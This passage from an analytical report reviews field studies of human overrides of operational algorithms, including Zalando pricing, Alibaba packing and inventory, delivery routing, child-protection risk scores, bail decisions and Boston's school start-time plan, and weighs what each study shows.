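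But the experiments do not prove that input adjustment is better, because neither randomly assigned merchants or products to one method or the other. In the first, merchants judged only parts that the tool had already flagged as poor sellers, where they may have had little scope to improve on its decisions. The second covered different products and a different decision, since stores could gain parts as well as lose them. Each percentage is also relative to the algorithm used in that experiment, and one algorithm may have been easier to improve on. A larger share of new products probably does not explain the difference, since only 3 per cent of the products in the second experiment were new. A direct test would randomly divide the same merchants' products between automation, overrides and input adjustment.

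People can also contribute their judgement while an algorithm is being trained, instead of adjusting its inputs or overriding its output. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* uses a laboratory experiment and a field study to compare several ways of combining judgement with a forecasting model. The most accurate was generally a method in which the algorithm used human judgement during training, repeatedly weighting it against the model's predictions. This method did better than letting people adjust the final forecast or using their judgement as an input. However, the comparison measured accuracy, which can be a poor guide to profit, as the spare-parts experiment shows.

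Adjusting a forecast also works better for conveying facts than values. A merchant who wants to keep a part for the sake of one loyal garage would have to overstate the part's expected sales, and the records would then show a forecasting error. The chain would need a separate way to add the constraint.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of overrides where this problem arose. When managers overrode a stocking model, they chose to stock less than it recommended 7 per cent of the time for company-owned stores and 37 per cent of the time for independent stores, in line with the independent owners' preferences. The study counted these reductions as worse decisions because the products would probably have sold, but an owner who has to pay for unsold stock might reasonably prefer to stock less.

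### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Price experiments can measure results much faster than experiments on slow-selling car parts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two price experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's algorithm predicts demand at 15 discount levels and chooses a discount for each product in each country. Its formal objective is profit, subject to a revenue target and limits on how far a price can move in a week.

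Category managers, who follow trends in one part of the range, can then propose a larger discount. They propose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it by country. Their changes affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

To limit the risk to its business, Zalando restricted the first experiment to price changes that looked unpromising. For each change, it compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. It ranked the changes by the difference and kept the worse half, which involved about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, it blocked the changes in randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the category managers.

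The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every human price change in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The effects of blocking on the products concerned were:

| | Unpromising changes only | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant effect |

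The 237 per cent figure probably looks so large because these products earned little with the managers' discounts. When Huelden and colleagues split the products by predicted quality, one half lost money on average and the other made a profit.

The average from the second experiment also combines two different effects. Blocking the half of changes with the better predictions reduced profit, so those managers had improved on the algorithm. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profit, but the effect was not statistically significant. The two effects differed by 43 percentage points. Across Zalando's whole range, the great majority of which no manager had changed, blocking had no significant effect on revenue or profit.

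Huelden and colleagues suggest using the predicted margin to let good changes through and stop bad ones. This is promising, but they did not randomly assign products to such a filter, so its benefit is inferred from the two halves. The filter also relies on the algorithm's own forecasts, so if a manager has spotted a trend that the forecasts miss, it may stop the change that would have helped most. The results show only that the ranking works on average.

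Profit is a narrower measure than the algorithm's objective, which also includes the revenue target. In the first experiment, blocking raised profit but cut revenue from those products by 60 per cent. If Zalando had to replace that revenue by discounting other products, it would lose some of the extra profit. The second experiment shows a sign of this, as blocking managers' discounts slightly lowered prices across the whole range. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm was rebalancing the overall price level.

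Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount meant to clear stock. Suppose Zalando has 100 jackets that cost €40 each. In the last two weeks of the season it can sell 20 at the full price of €60, for a profit of €400, or 60 at €45, for a profit of €300. The discount lowers profit by €100 over those two weeks. But if Zalando then has to sell the remaining jackets for €20 each, it loses €1,200 overall at the full price and €500 with the discount.

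### Packers who choose a different box

At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to put in the items, so that little space is wasted. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

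The study distinguishes two kinds of deviation from the algorithm's packing instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and uses it to find a better solution, for example because a coat folds smaller than its listed dimensions. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly. For example, if eight items fit into a small box in only one arrangement, a packer in a hurry may take a larger box.

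Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

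Packing time is more informative than the rate of switching to larger boxes, because an algorithm could lower that rate without improving anything, by prescribing larger boxes from the start. The method uses the same idea as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence, in which the best advice depends on what people will do with it.

The experiment shows that a record of packers' changes can help improve an optimiser. It does not show whether Alibaba should let packers change the box, because packers in both groups could do so. Some packers may have chosen a larger box to protect a fragile item, a benefit that neither packing time nor use of space measures. The new algorithm could allow for that habit without data on the reason for it, as long as the habit was predictable.

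### Matching legal cases to analysts in Peru

Packers change individual instructions, but an organisation can also remove human judgement from a whole stage of the work. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tried this in 2023, when it had a large backlog of cases against companies. Team leaders had always decided which legal analyst would handle each case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared their choices with an algorithm's across 1,405 cases. The algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts, and team leaders assigned cases to the other 39.

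The algorithm worked in four steps:

1. It shuffled the cases in each economic sector and divided them as evenly as possible among that sector's analysts.
2. For each analyst, it solved a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the available time.
3. It put the chosen cases in order and gave each stage a start and end date.
4. It repeated this for 100 different shuffles and kept the plan with the most cases due to finish by 31 December.

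Ferreira and Cermeño León preregistered the hypothesis that the algorithm would increase the share of cases finished on time. But analysts given managers' lists finished 44.1 per cent of cases on time, compared with 37.8 per cent for those given the algorithm's lists. The gap was 5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences among cases and among analysts. When they repeatedly reassigned analysts to the two groups at random on paper, a gap at least this large appeared about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence that analysts did worse with the algorithm's lists is suggestive rather than conclusive.

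Managers seem to have done better by giving complex cases to analysts who could handle them. On the managers' lists, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than other analysts to receive a complex case. On the algorithm's lists, the difference was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the loss in timely completion came from complex cases, although this pattern was weaker in another version of the analysis.

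OEFA's algorithm estimated how long a case would take from its sector and complexity, regardless of who handled it. Suppose an experienced analyst needs ten days for a complex case and a new one needs 20. Either can finish a simple case in five days, and each has 12 days. If the experienced analyst gets the complex case, they finish both cases on time. If the new analyst gets it, only the simple case is finished on time. The algorithm would treat these two plans as equally good, and trying 100 shuffles would not help it choose between them.

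Some of what the managers knew could have gone into the model. OEFA's records included analysts' years of experience, although 34 analysts had not yet been hired when the agency ran the algorithm. Team leaders also knew relevant facts that were not in the records, such as how well someone wrote or coped with deadlines. The managers' task may also have been unusually easy, because the experiment left them fewer analysts to assign and more time to think about each one.

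The algorithm's suggested completion dates were more useful than its assignments. OEFA showed the dates for a random selection of cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The benefit appeared mainly on managers' lists, though the difference from the algorithm's lists was not statistically significant. The most promising arrangement was therefore for managers to choose the analyst and software to propose the schedule.

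The study measured performance by the share of cases closed by 31 December. This measure leaves out how evenly work was distributed, although OEFA had wanted the algorithm to balance workloads, so a plan that was fairer to staff could score worse. A manager who gave a new analyst a difficult case as training would also score worse. The researchers found no clear change in fines or appeals, but they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough.

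### A risk score for child protection workers

The child protection experiment used a measure of success that differed from the algorithm's objective. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect, and have time to investigate about 30 per cent of them. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

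Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county made the score available for randomly selected households. The sample included 4,681 children, and teams looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they had it. Grimon and Mills then checked statewide hospital records, which neither the workers nor the algorithm had used.

Children had 21 per cent fewer later hospital admissions for injury when the teams had the score available while discussing their cases (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

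The teams seem to have achieved this by judging individual cases better. They did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards. The teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new report.

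If the researchers had judged the tool by how closely workers followed its score, they would have concluded that it had failed. A high score means that a child is at risk, but it doesn't show whether another visit would help. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. A visit that lowers one child's risk from 50 to 48 per cent does less good than one that lowers another's from 20 to 10.

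The law also imposes constraints that the score omits. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history with the agency. They should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe what the law defines as abuse or neglect. The county therefore could not let the algorithm decide alone.

Grimon and Mills therefore simulated that arrangement by selecting the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They had to guess what would have happened to children the workers and the algorithm treated differently, and they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that a child the workers had investigated would have been no worse off without the visit. Over a realistic range of benefits from investigation, workers with the score still did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the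 difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is fairly good evidence of augmentation, but the case for complementarity depends on the simulation.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a more direct comparison, a field experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications separately and together. The combination did better than either alone in all four versions of the task, especially when people overrode the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its output.

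In child protection, equity was another aim that the score did not include. Among children with similar, below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other children. With the score, the rates were similar, although the sample included only 170 Black children. Following the simulated algorithm would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Human judgement and the algorithm may therefore each have limited an inequality that the other would have produced.

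Even hospital records omit part of what matters to these families. They don't show the benefit when a worker spares a family an unnecessary investigation, which can be intrusive and traumatic.

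## Records of people departing from optimised plans, and what algorithms learn from them

Few organisations run experiments on their staff, but many have records of what their software planned and what people then did. These records can cover millions of decisions made on ordinary working days. They are harder to interpret than experiments because people chose when to depart from the plan. Some of the largest collections come from delivery companies, which log the time and place of every stop.

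### How often drivers leave the planned order

As students at MIT, Li and Phillips compared a year of planned and actual delivery routes at a large soft drink company:

| | Mexico | United States | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 | 55,525 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Routes that left the planned order | 45.8% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Added distance on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

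They measured distance in straight lines between stops, so the last row reflects only the order of the stops, not the choice of streets. When drivers had more customers to visit, they were more likely to deviate and added proportionally more distance.

Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations add no economic value. This is plausible for Mexico, where the extra distance was large. In the United States, an extra 1.7 per cent on a typical route of 107 kilometres is less than two kilometres, and a driver could easily recover that time by finding a parking space sooner. Also, if routes are judged by distance, any departure from a shortest route is a loss, whatever the driver's reason.

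Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, looked more closely at when couriers deviate, using six months of records from the Chinese logistics company Cainiao that covered 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. They did not know what route the couriers' own software had suggested, if any. Instead, they trained a model to predict travel times, computed the fastest route for 54,390 trips of three to 19 stops, and recomputed it after each delivery. The courier's next stop matched the computed one 47 per cent of the time overall, 65 per cent when two stops remained, and less than 30 per cent when there were 14 or more.

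Couriers tended to choose nearby stops. Other things being equal, they were 1.65 times as likely to choose the computed stop as another stop, but this advantage disappeared once the computed stop was about 37 per cent further away. They favoured nearby stops more strongly when many parcels remained and during the evening rush hour. This habit can make a route longer. For example, if stops lie five minutes east, six minutes west and 30 minutes east of the courier, always driving to the nearest remaining stop takes 5 + 11 + 36 = 52 minutes, while going west first takes 6 + 11 + 25 = 42.

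The model predicted that the median route couriers took would take 54 per cent longer than the computed one. Couriers with more than 11 days' experience did no better than newer ones at the median, although they had fewer extremely slow routes. Couriers did not seem to be avoiding traffic that the model had missed, because their routes took a median of 51 per cent longer than predicted.

Deviating probably adds less time than estimated. No courier drove the computed routes for comparison, and an optimiser tends to pick routes whose times the model has underestimated. If two routes both take 200 minutes, and the model is equally likely to be 20 minutes too high or too low on each, the lower of the two predictions averages 190 minutes. Choosing that route appears to save ten minutes but saves nothing. The apparent saving can be larger with thousands of possible routes. The data also lacked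 details about customers and parcels, so a courier who hurried to catch someone leaving for work would look inefficient.

### What a shortest-route model leaves out

When Amazon set out to learn from its drivers in 2021, it listed some of the things they know that its models don't capture: which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul add that a courier may avoid streets near schools in the morning, or visit offices when somebody is there to take the parcel.

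Knowing where parking is difficult can change the best route. For example, if three customers live around a square where finding a space takes six minutes, a model that counts only driving time may send the van there twice, serving one customer on the way out and two on the way back. A driver who serves all three together may drive four minutes more but saves a six-minute search for a space. A planner could account for the search by adding six minutes to every drive into the square from elsewhere.

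That works for one square, but a city has thousands of such places, and drivers cannot always explain what they do. In *A Contextual Framework for Learning Routing Experiences in Last-mile Delivery*, Sun and Arslan (2024) describe what drivers know as tacit knowledge and propose learning it from their routes.

### Learning the order of zones from Amazon's drivers

Amazon and MIT tested this idea in a public competition with 2,285 participants. Amazon released 6,112 real routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops each. The data included travel times, delivery windows and the order in which the driver visited the stops. Amazon also graded each route's quality as high, medium or low, but did not disclose its criteria.

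Competitors had to predict the order that drivers followed on 3,072 other, high-quality routes. For each route, the scoring rule multiplied two measures of the difference between the predicted and actual orders, then scaled the result. One measure used only the stops' positions in the sequence, and the other also used the travel times between stops. A perfect match scored 0, and random orders averaged about 0.92.

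The winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), describe their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. They first computed the fastest route for each of 1,107 high-quality examples. The drivers' routes took 204 minutes of travel on average, 12.9 per cent longer than the fastest ones. Cook and colleagues then looked for rules that the drivers' routes followed and the fastest routes broke.

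Amazon gives each stop a zone code, and the most obvious rule was that drivers usually finished one zone before starting another. They also moved through the zones in a regular pattern. On one route, the driver visited zones 2.1D, 2.2D and 2.3D, then came back through 2.3C, 2.2C and 2.1C. To predict the order of zones on a new route, the software found a past route from the same depot that shared many zones with it, giving high-quality routes twice as much weight as low-quality ones. If the driver on that past route had visited zone A before zone B, the software added a constraint that the new route do the same.

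To apply these constraints, the algorithm gives each route T a travel time, len(T), and a penalty, pen(T), which is zero only if the route obeys every rule. It makes small changes to the route and accepts a new version T′ only if

len(T′) < len(T) and pen(T′) ≤ pen(T).

A change therefore has to save time without breaking the rules any further. The algorithm repeats the search from different starting routes and keeps the result with the lowest value of 1,500 × pen(T) + len(T). The average scores improved as Cook and colleagues added constraints:

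| Constraints on the route | Score |
|---|---|
| None (fastest route) | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before starting another | 0.048 |
| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also keep groups of related zones together | 0.027 |
| Also visit the zones within a group in sequence | 0.020 |

When the researchers gave the software each driver's actual order of zones, the score fell to 0.005. Most of the remaining error therefore came from predicting the order of zones rather than the order of stops within them.

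On the hidden routes, an earlier version of the method won with a score of 0.0248, ahead of 0.0353 and 0.0391 for the next two teams. Arslan was on the third-placed team. Its later method multiplies the travel time between two stops by a learned weight, which is higher for moves that experienced drivers tend to avoid, and then runs an ordinary route optimiser on the altered times. Sun and Arslan report that this improved the team's result by 23.1 per cent, making it the second best published for the test routes.

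It isn't clear how much of this reflects drivers' knowledge. The drivers had started from routes that Amazon's software proposed, and Amazon did not release those proposals. The tidy zone sequence may come from the planning software or from the way workers load the vans. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far their method recovers the drivers' behaviour rather than Amazon's planning.

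The competition also rewarded imitating drivers even when they missed delivery windows, which they did 647 times on the 1,107 example routes. When Cook and colleagues added the windows to their final set of constraints, their score worsened from 0.020 to 0.021, although customers would presumably have preferred routes that met the windows.

Few addresses or streets appeared more than once in the data, so the software learned about zones rather than individual customers. It could not have learned, for example, that a night worker at a particular address wants afternoon deliveries. Cook and colleagues expect that larger datasets, with repeated visits to the same streets, would let their method learn local preferences.

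### Shared knowledge and shared habits

Software that learns from drivers may learn their bad habits as well as their knowledge. Dieter, Caron and Schryen propose a way to separate the two in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*. They assume that many drivers share knowledge of local conditions, while personal preferences vary and so do not produce consistent patterns. Their system predicts the route a driver would take, then finds the cheapest route that differs from the prediction by no more than a chosen amount. A looser limit gives the optimiser more freedom to cut costs but allows the plan to move further from what drivers do.

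The assumption is reasonable for quirks such as one driver's fondness for a particular café, but the Shanghai results show where it can fail. Hundreds of couriers tended to drive to the nearest stop, so a system that treated common patterns as knowledge would learn this too. It would also tend to discard a fact that only one courier knew. Checking whether a pattern is useful requires data on outcomes, such as parking time or failed deliveries, as well as a record of what drivers usually do.

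### An ordering rule inside a learned policy

Designers can also build a human rule into an algorithm. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba did this for its online marketplace Tmall. The system uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from simulated experience which decisions lead to good results. An ordinary network of this kind outputs an order quantity directly and has to learn from scratch that a full warehouse needs no more stock. Training is also sensitive to technical settings, and each attempt at Alibaba took about a day.

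DeepStock's network instead sets a target stock level, and the order is whatever is needed to reach it:

order = max(target − stock in hand or on the way, 0).

A second rule ties the target to demand. The network sets weights for recent sales, longer-term sales, near forecasts, more distant forecasts and a constant. If it sets a target of 500 units and the warehouse has 420 in hand or on the way, it orders 80. If the warehouse has 520, it orders nothing. The rules do not strictly limit the network, which could in principle learn to undo them, but they give it a sensible starting point. In tests on past data, networks with the rules did better than those without, especially when there was little time to tune the settings.

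In July 2024, Alibaba tried the system on a tenth of its international products. Compared with the rest, these products spent 9.53 fewer days in stock and ran out slightly less often. Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway. After a wider launch in April 2025, Xie and colleagues simulated what the previous algorithms would have done. Compared with this simulation, the new system cut the time in stock by one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out. By October 2025 it managed all the stock that Alibaba itself sold on Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

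The rules came from inventory theory, not from records of managers' overrides, though Columbia Business School describes them as logic that experienced managers already use. The comparisons were with other algorithms, not human buyers. They show that human knowledge can improve an algorithm, but not that a manager should review its orders.

### What remains after a constraint is learned

The routing competition and DeepStock both suggest that an algorithm can take over a human constraint that is regular enough, whether people state the rule or only act on it. People then don't have to make the same correction by hand every day. Alibaba applied this idea in its packing experiment by adjusting its instructions to account for changes that packers predictably made.

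With enough repeat deliveries, an algorithm could learn even the night worker's preference. If number 14 would otherwise get its deliveries in the afternoon half the time, eight afternoon deliveries in a row would happen by chance once in 256 cases. But a company with 10,000 regular customers would expect about 39 such runs by chance, so it should wait for more deliveries or ask the courier.

The software would learn the rule but not the reason for it. If the customer switched to a day job, the courier might hear about it the same day, but the software would still schedule afternoon deliveries. As long as the courier followed the plan, the new records would seem to confirm the old rule.

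People can therefore still contribute facts that are too new or too rare to form a pattern, and notice when the reason for a pattern no longer holds. They also decide what the algorithm should copy or aim for. Amazon had to grade its routes before anyone could learn from the good ones. Alibaba had to decide how to weigh running out of stock against holding slow-moving stock, and in its tests it gave running out twice the weight.

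### Overrides that followed an old routine or another aim

Other records give less reason to preserve what people do. The Spanish fashion retailer Zara introduced software to recommend price cuts during its clearance sales after a 2008 pilot raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers could ignore the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0 per cent of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent in countries with franchised stores.

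Before they had the software, managers cut a price if the stock would not sell out by the end of the sales at the current rate. They also merged price groups to reduce the number of decisions. Their overrides fit this routine, as they were more likely to override a recommendation when a product was selling slowly, and they often cut prices that the software would have kept. Clearing stock can reduce revenue. If a store has 100 shirts and can sell 70 at €20 or all 100 at €13, selling them all brings in €100 less. The managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so their pay gave them no obvious reason to clear stock when doing so reduced revenue.

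Zara then showed managers a measure of revenue, which made no clear difference. A year later, it added each manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchises followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. If most overrides had been based on local knowledge, this extra number should have mattered less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers deviated but did not measure how much each deviation earned. Some overrides may have been good, and the 5.8 per cent gain in the pilot does not show how much revenue the later overrides lost.

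City restaurant inspectors had several legitimate aims to balance. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied a pilot in which inspectors received lists of restaurants to visit. The lists mixed, in random order, restaurants that the inspectors themselves had ranked highly with restaurants that one of two algorithms had ranked highly. The department did not tell inspectors that algorithms were involved.

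Restaurants chosen by the algorithms had over 50 per cent more violations than those chosen by inspectors. A simple average of past violations worked nearly as well as a complex model that also used Yelp data. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own.

Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors were saving travel time, catching up on overdue inspections, or concentrating on serious violations or popular restaurants. They found little sign of improvement on any of these. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude that inspectors overrode the rankings partly to pursue other aims, but did not achieve better outcomes. Inspectors may still have pursued some aim that the researchers did not measure.

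### Outcomes that nobody sees

The inspection study could count violations only at restaurants that inspectors visited. If inspectors had visited the algorithms' choices only when they suspected a problem, the algorithms would have looked better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that this could explain the whole gap, but the same difficulty affects almost any record of overrides, because people do not override at random and the outcome of the option they rejected is often unknown.

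Bail decisions show the problem especially clearly. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule it. Suppose a judge releases ten defendants the algorithm would have detained, and detains ten it would have released. Three of the ten released defendants commit misconduct. The judge's changes increased misconduct if only one of the ten detained defendants would have committed it, but reduced misconduct if the judge knew something about them and five would have. The records don't directly show how many would have, because all ten were in jail.

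In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimate the missing outcomes in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge would look worse just for releasing more people.

They also rely on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. Among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80 per cent might see misconduct by 10 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent might see 12 per cent. Extending the line suggests a rate of 14 per cent if the whole group were released, as it would be by an algorithm that used this score as its cutoff. If the group makes up 70 per cent of all defendants, 14 per cent is the benchmark for a judge who releases 70 per cent overall. If 17 per cent of the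 defendants that judge releases commit misconduct, the judge has done three percentage points worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues repeat the calculation at many risk scores to find a benchmark for each judge.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random, and 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm. The other 10 per cent did better. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so the difference probably came from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after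 hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

The method has to extrapolate beyond the judges' actual decisions, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. It also requires knowing the judges' goal. In this city, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results held when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct or looked at different groups of defendants.

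A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation may not agree with it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. An algorithm trained on these decisions would partly be learning from its own earlier advice.

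A delivery company could use the bail study's approach to find out which couriers' changes are worth copying, if it assigned couriers to similar rounds at random. It would first have to decide what to measure, because no law specifies this.

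## Two school districts: Boston's abandoned timetable and San Francisco's adopted one

Deciding what to measure is harder when one plan affects tens of thousands of families. Boston and San Francisco both worked with researchers to optimise their schools' start times. Boston withdrew its timetable in December 2017, about two weeks after announcing it, while San Francisco introduced one in 2021 and kept it. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who were doctoral students at MIT during the Boston work, took part in both projects.

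### What Boston asked for

Staggered start times reduce transport costs because one bus can serve several schools. Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73 per cent of secondary students started at 8:00 or earlier, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary students did not finish until 4:10 pm. The most popular start times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but starting every school then would have been extremely expensive.

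The district consulted quite widely. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the city's School Committee, reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey and more than 300 people came to 17 events. The survey asked how much people liked each start time from 7:00 to 9:30. At one large elementary school, where 76 parents replied, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it.

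After winning the city's competition to design better bus routes, Delarue, Martin and their adviser Dimitris Bertsimas extended their algorithm to start times. Ito lists the aims in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*: later starts for high schools, fewer young children going home after dark, suitable times for special education, more equity between families, and no increase in cost.

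The School Committee voted unanimously for the change on 6 December 2017. The district announced the individual schools' times only the next day, according to a statement by parents and students that the Boston Teachers Union published. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools, or 84 per cent, would have new times. The plan did very well on its main aims. The share of secondary students starting after 8:00 would rise from 27 to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 per cent.

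Whether Boston's plan was fairer depended on the measure. WGBH's *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) gives figures from the superintendent, Tommy Chang. Ten per cent of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Latino students. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. This would have removed the gap between groups by giving more young children in all of them an early start.

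Ellen Goodman, a law professor, uses a different measure in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Across all ages, about 54 per cent of students in each major group would start between 8:00 and 9:00 under the plan, compared with 39 per cent of white students under the old timetable. Goodman writes that the model achieved this balance by optimising for equity, whereas Chang said the times were more balanced because the scheduling had not used race.

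### What the timetable left out

The most obvious omission was a limit on how far each school could move. Seventeen elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more, some of them from 9:30 to 7:15. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. An optimiser could use this directly as a constraint on every school:

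|new start − old start| ≤ 60 minutes.

Survey respondents had rated start times rather than changes to them. Few parents seem to have realised that later high school starts would mean earlier starts for younger children. The alliance of parents and students said that nobody had asked whether they would support earlier elementary starts. The survey had asked parents of younger children to rate early times, but the question did not describe these as a trade-off for letting teenagers sleep later.

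Goodman mentions families who would have had to manage up to three bus schedules and spend 90 minutes getting all their children off to school. A model that scores each school separately misses this problem, because each school's start time may be acceptable by itself. To account for it, the model would need data on how many families have children at each pair of schools, and a penalty when the start times at those schools are far apart.

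The district knew about the cost of childcare, since its own presentation listed after-school support among the concerns it had heard. But the plan's aims included saving money on buses and apparently took no account of families' extra childcare bills. One parent calculated that after-school care for two children at a local YMCA cost over $700 a month, even before the extra hours. In Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*, a campaigner for later high-school starts sums up how the plan looked to many people: "You're reducing the bus budget by making me pay for daycare."

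Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the new times. Chang withdrew the times in a letter on 22 December, writing that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints the letter in full.

Would Wu's limit have saved the plan? A small example shows what it might have cost. Suppose nine equally large schools share three buses, and each bus serves one school at 7:30, one at 8:30 and one at 9:30. Three high schools start at 7:30, three elementary schools at 8:30 and three more at 9:30. Two plans give every high school a start after 8:00 without adding a bus:

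| | High schools | Elementary schools now at 8:30 | Elementary schools now at 9:30 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 2 hours |
| Plan B | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 1 hour |

Plan A moves the three elementary schools that now start at 9:30 to 7:30, so no elementary school finishes late. Plan B respects the one-hour limit, but three elementary schools still finish late. With three buses, no plan can avoid this under the limit, because some schools have to start at 9:30 and only elementary schools have current start times close enough to that. The limit would therefore protect some families at the expense of others. When Boston dropped its timetable, the teachers' union welcomed the decision but called it difficult news for schools that started at 9:30 and for families who had been happy about later high school start times.

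### Boston kept the bus routes

The district did adopt the routing algorithm. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that it cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. Goodman puts the saving at $3 million to $5 million a year. According to Route Fifty (2019), by the algorithm's third year the district ran it each summer to create a master schedule, and staff then changed the routes by hand during the school year.

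Families probably accepted the new routes more easily because a change of route affects them less than a change of start time. A new route may bring a child home ten minutes later, but if school ends two hours earlier, someone may have to stop work. The district could also adjust a route slightly without disturbing the rest of the city, whereas moving one school's start time affects every other school that shares its buses.

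### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, the San Francisco Unified School District asked Delarue for help with a similar problem. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. Before the pandemic, the district's schools had started at 18 or 19 different times, which made it hard to share buses.

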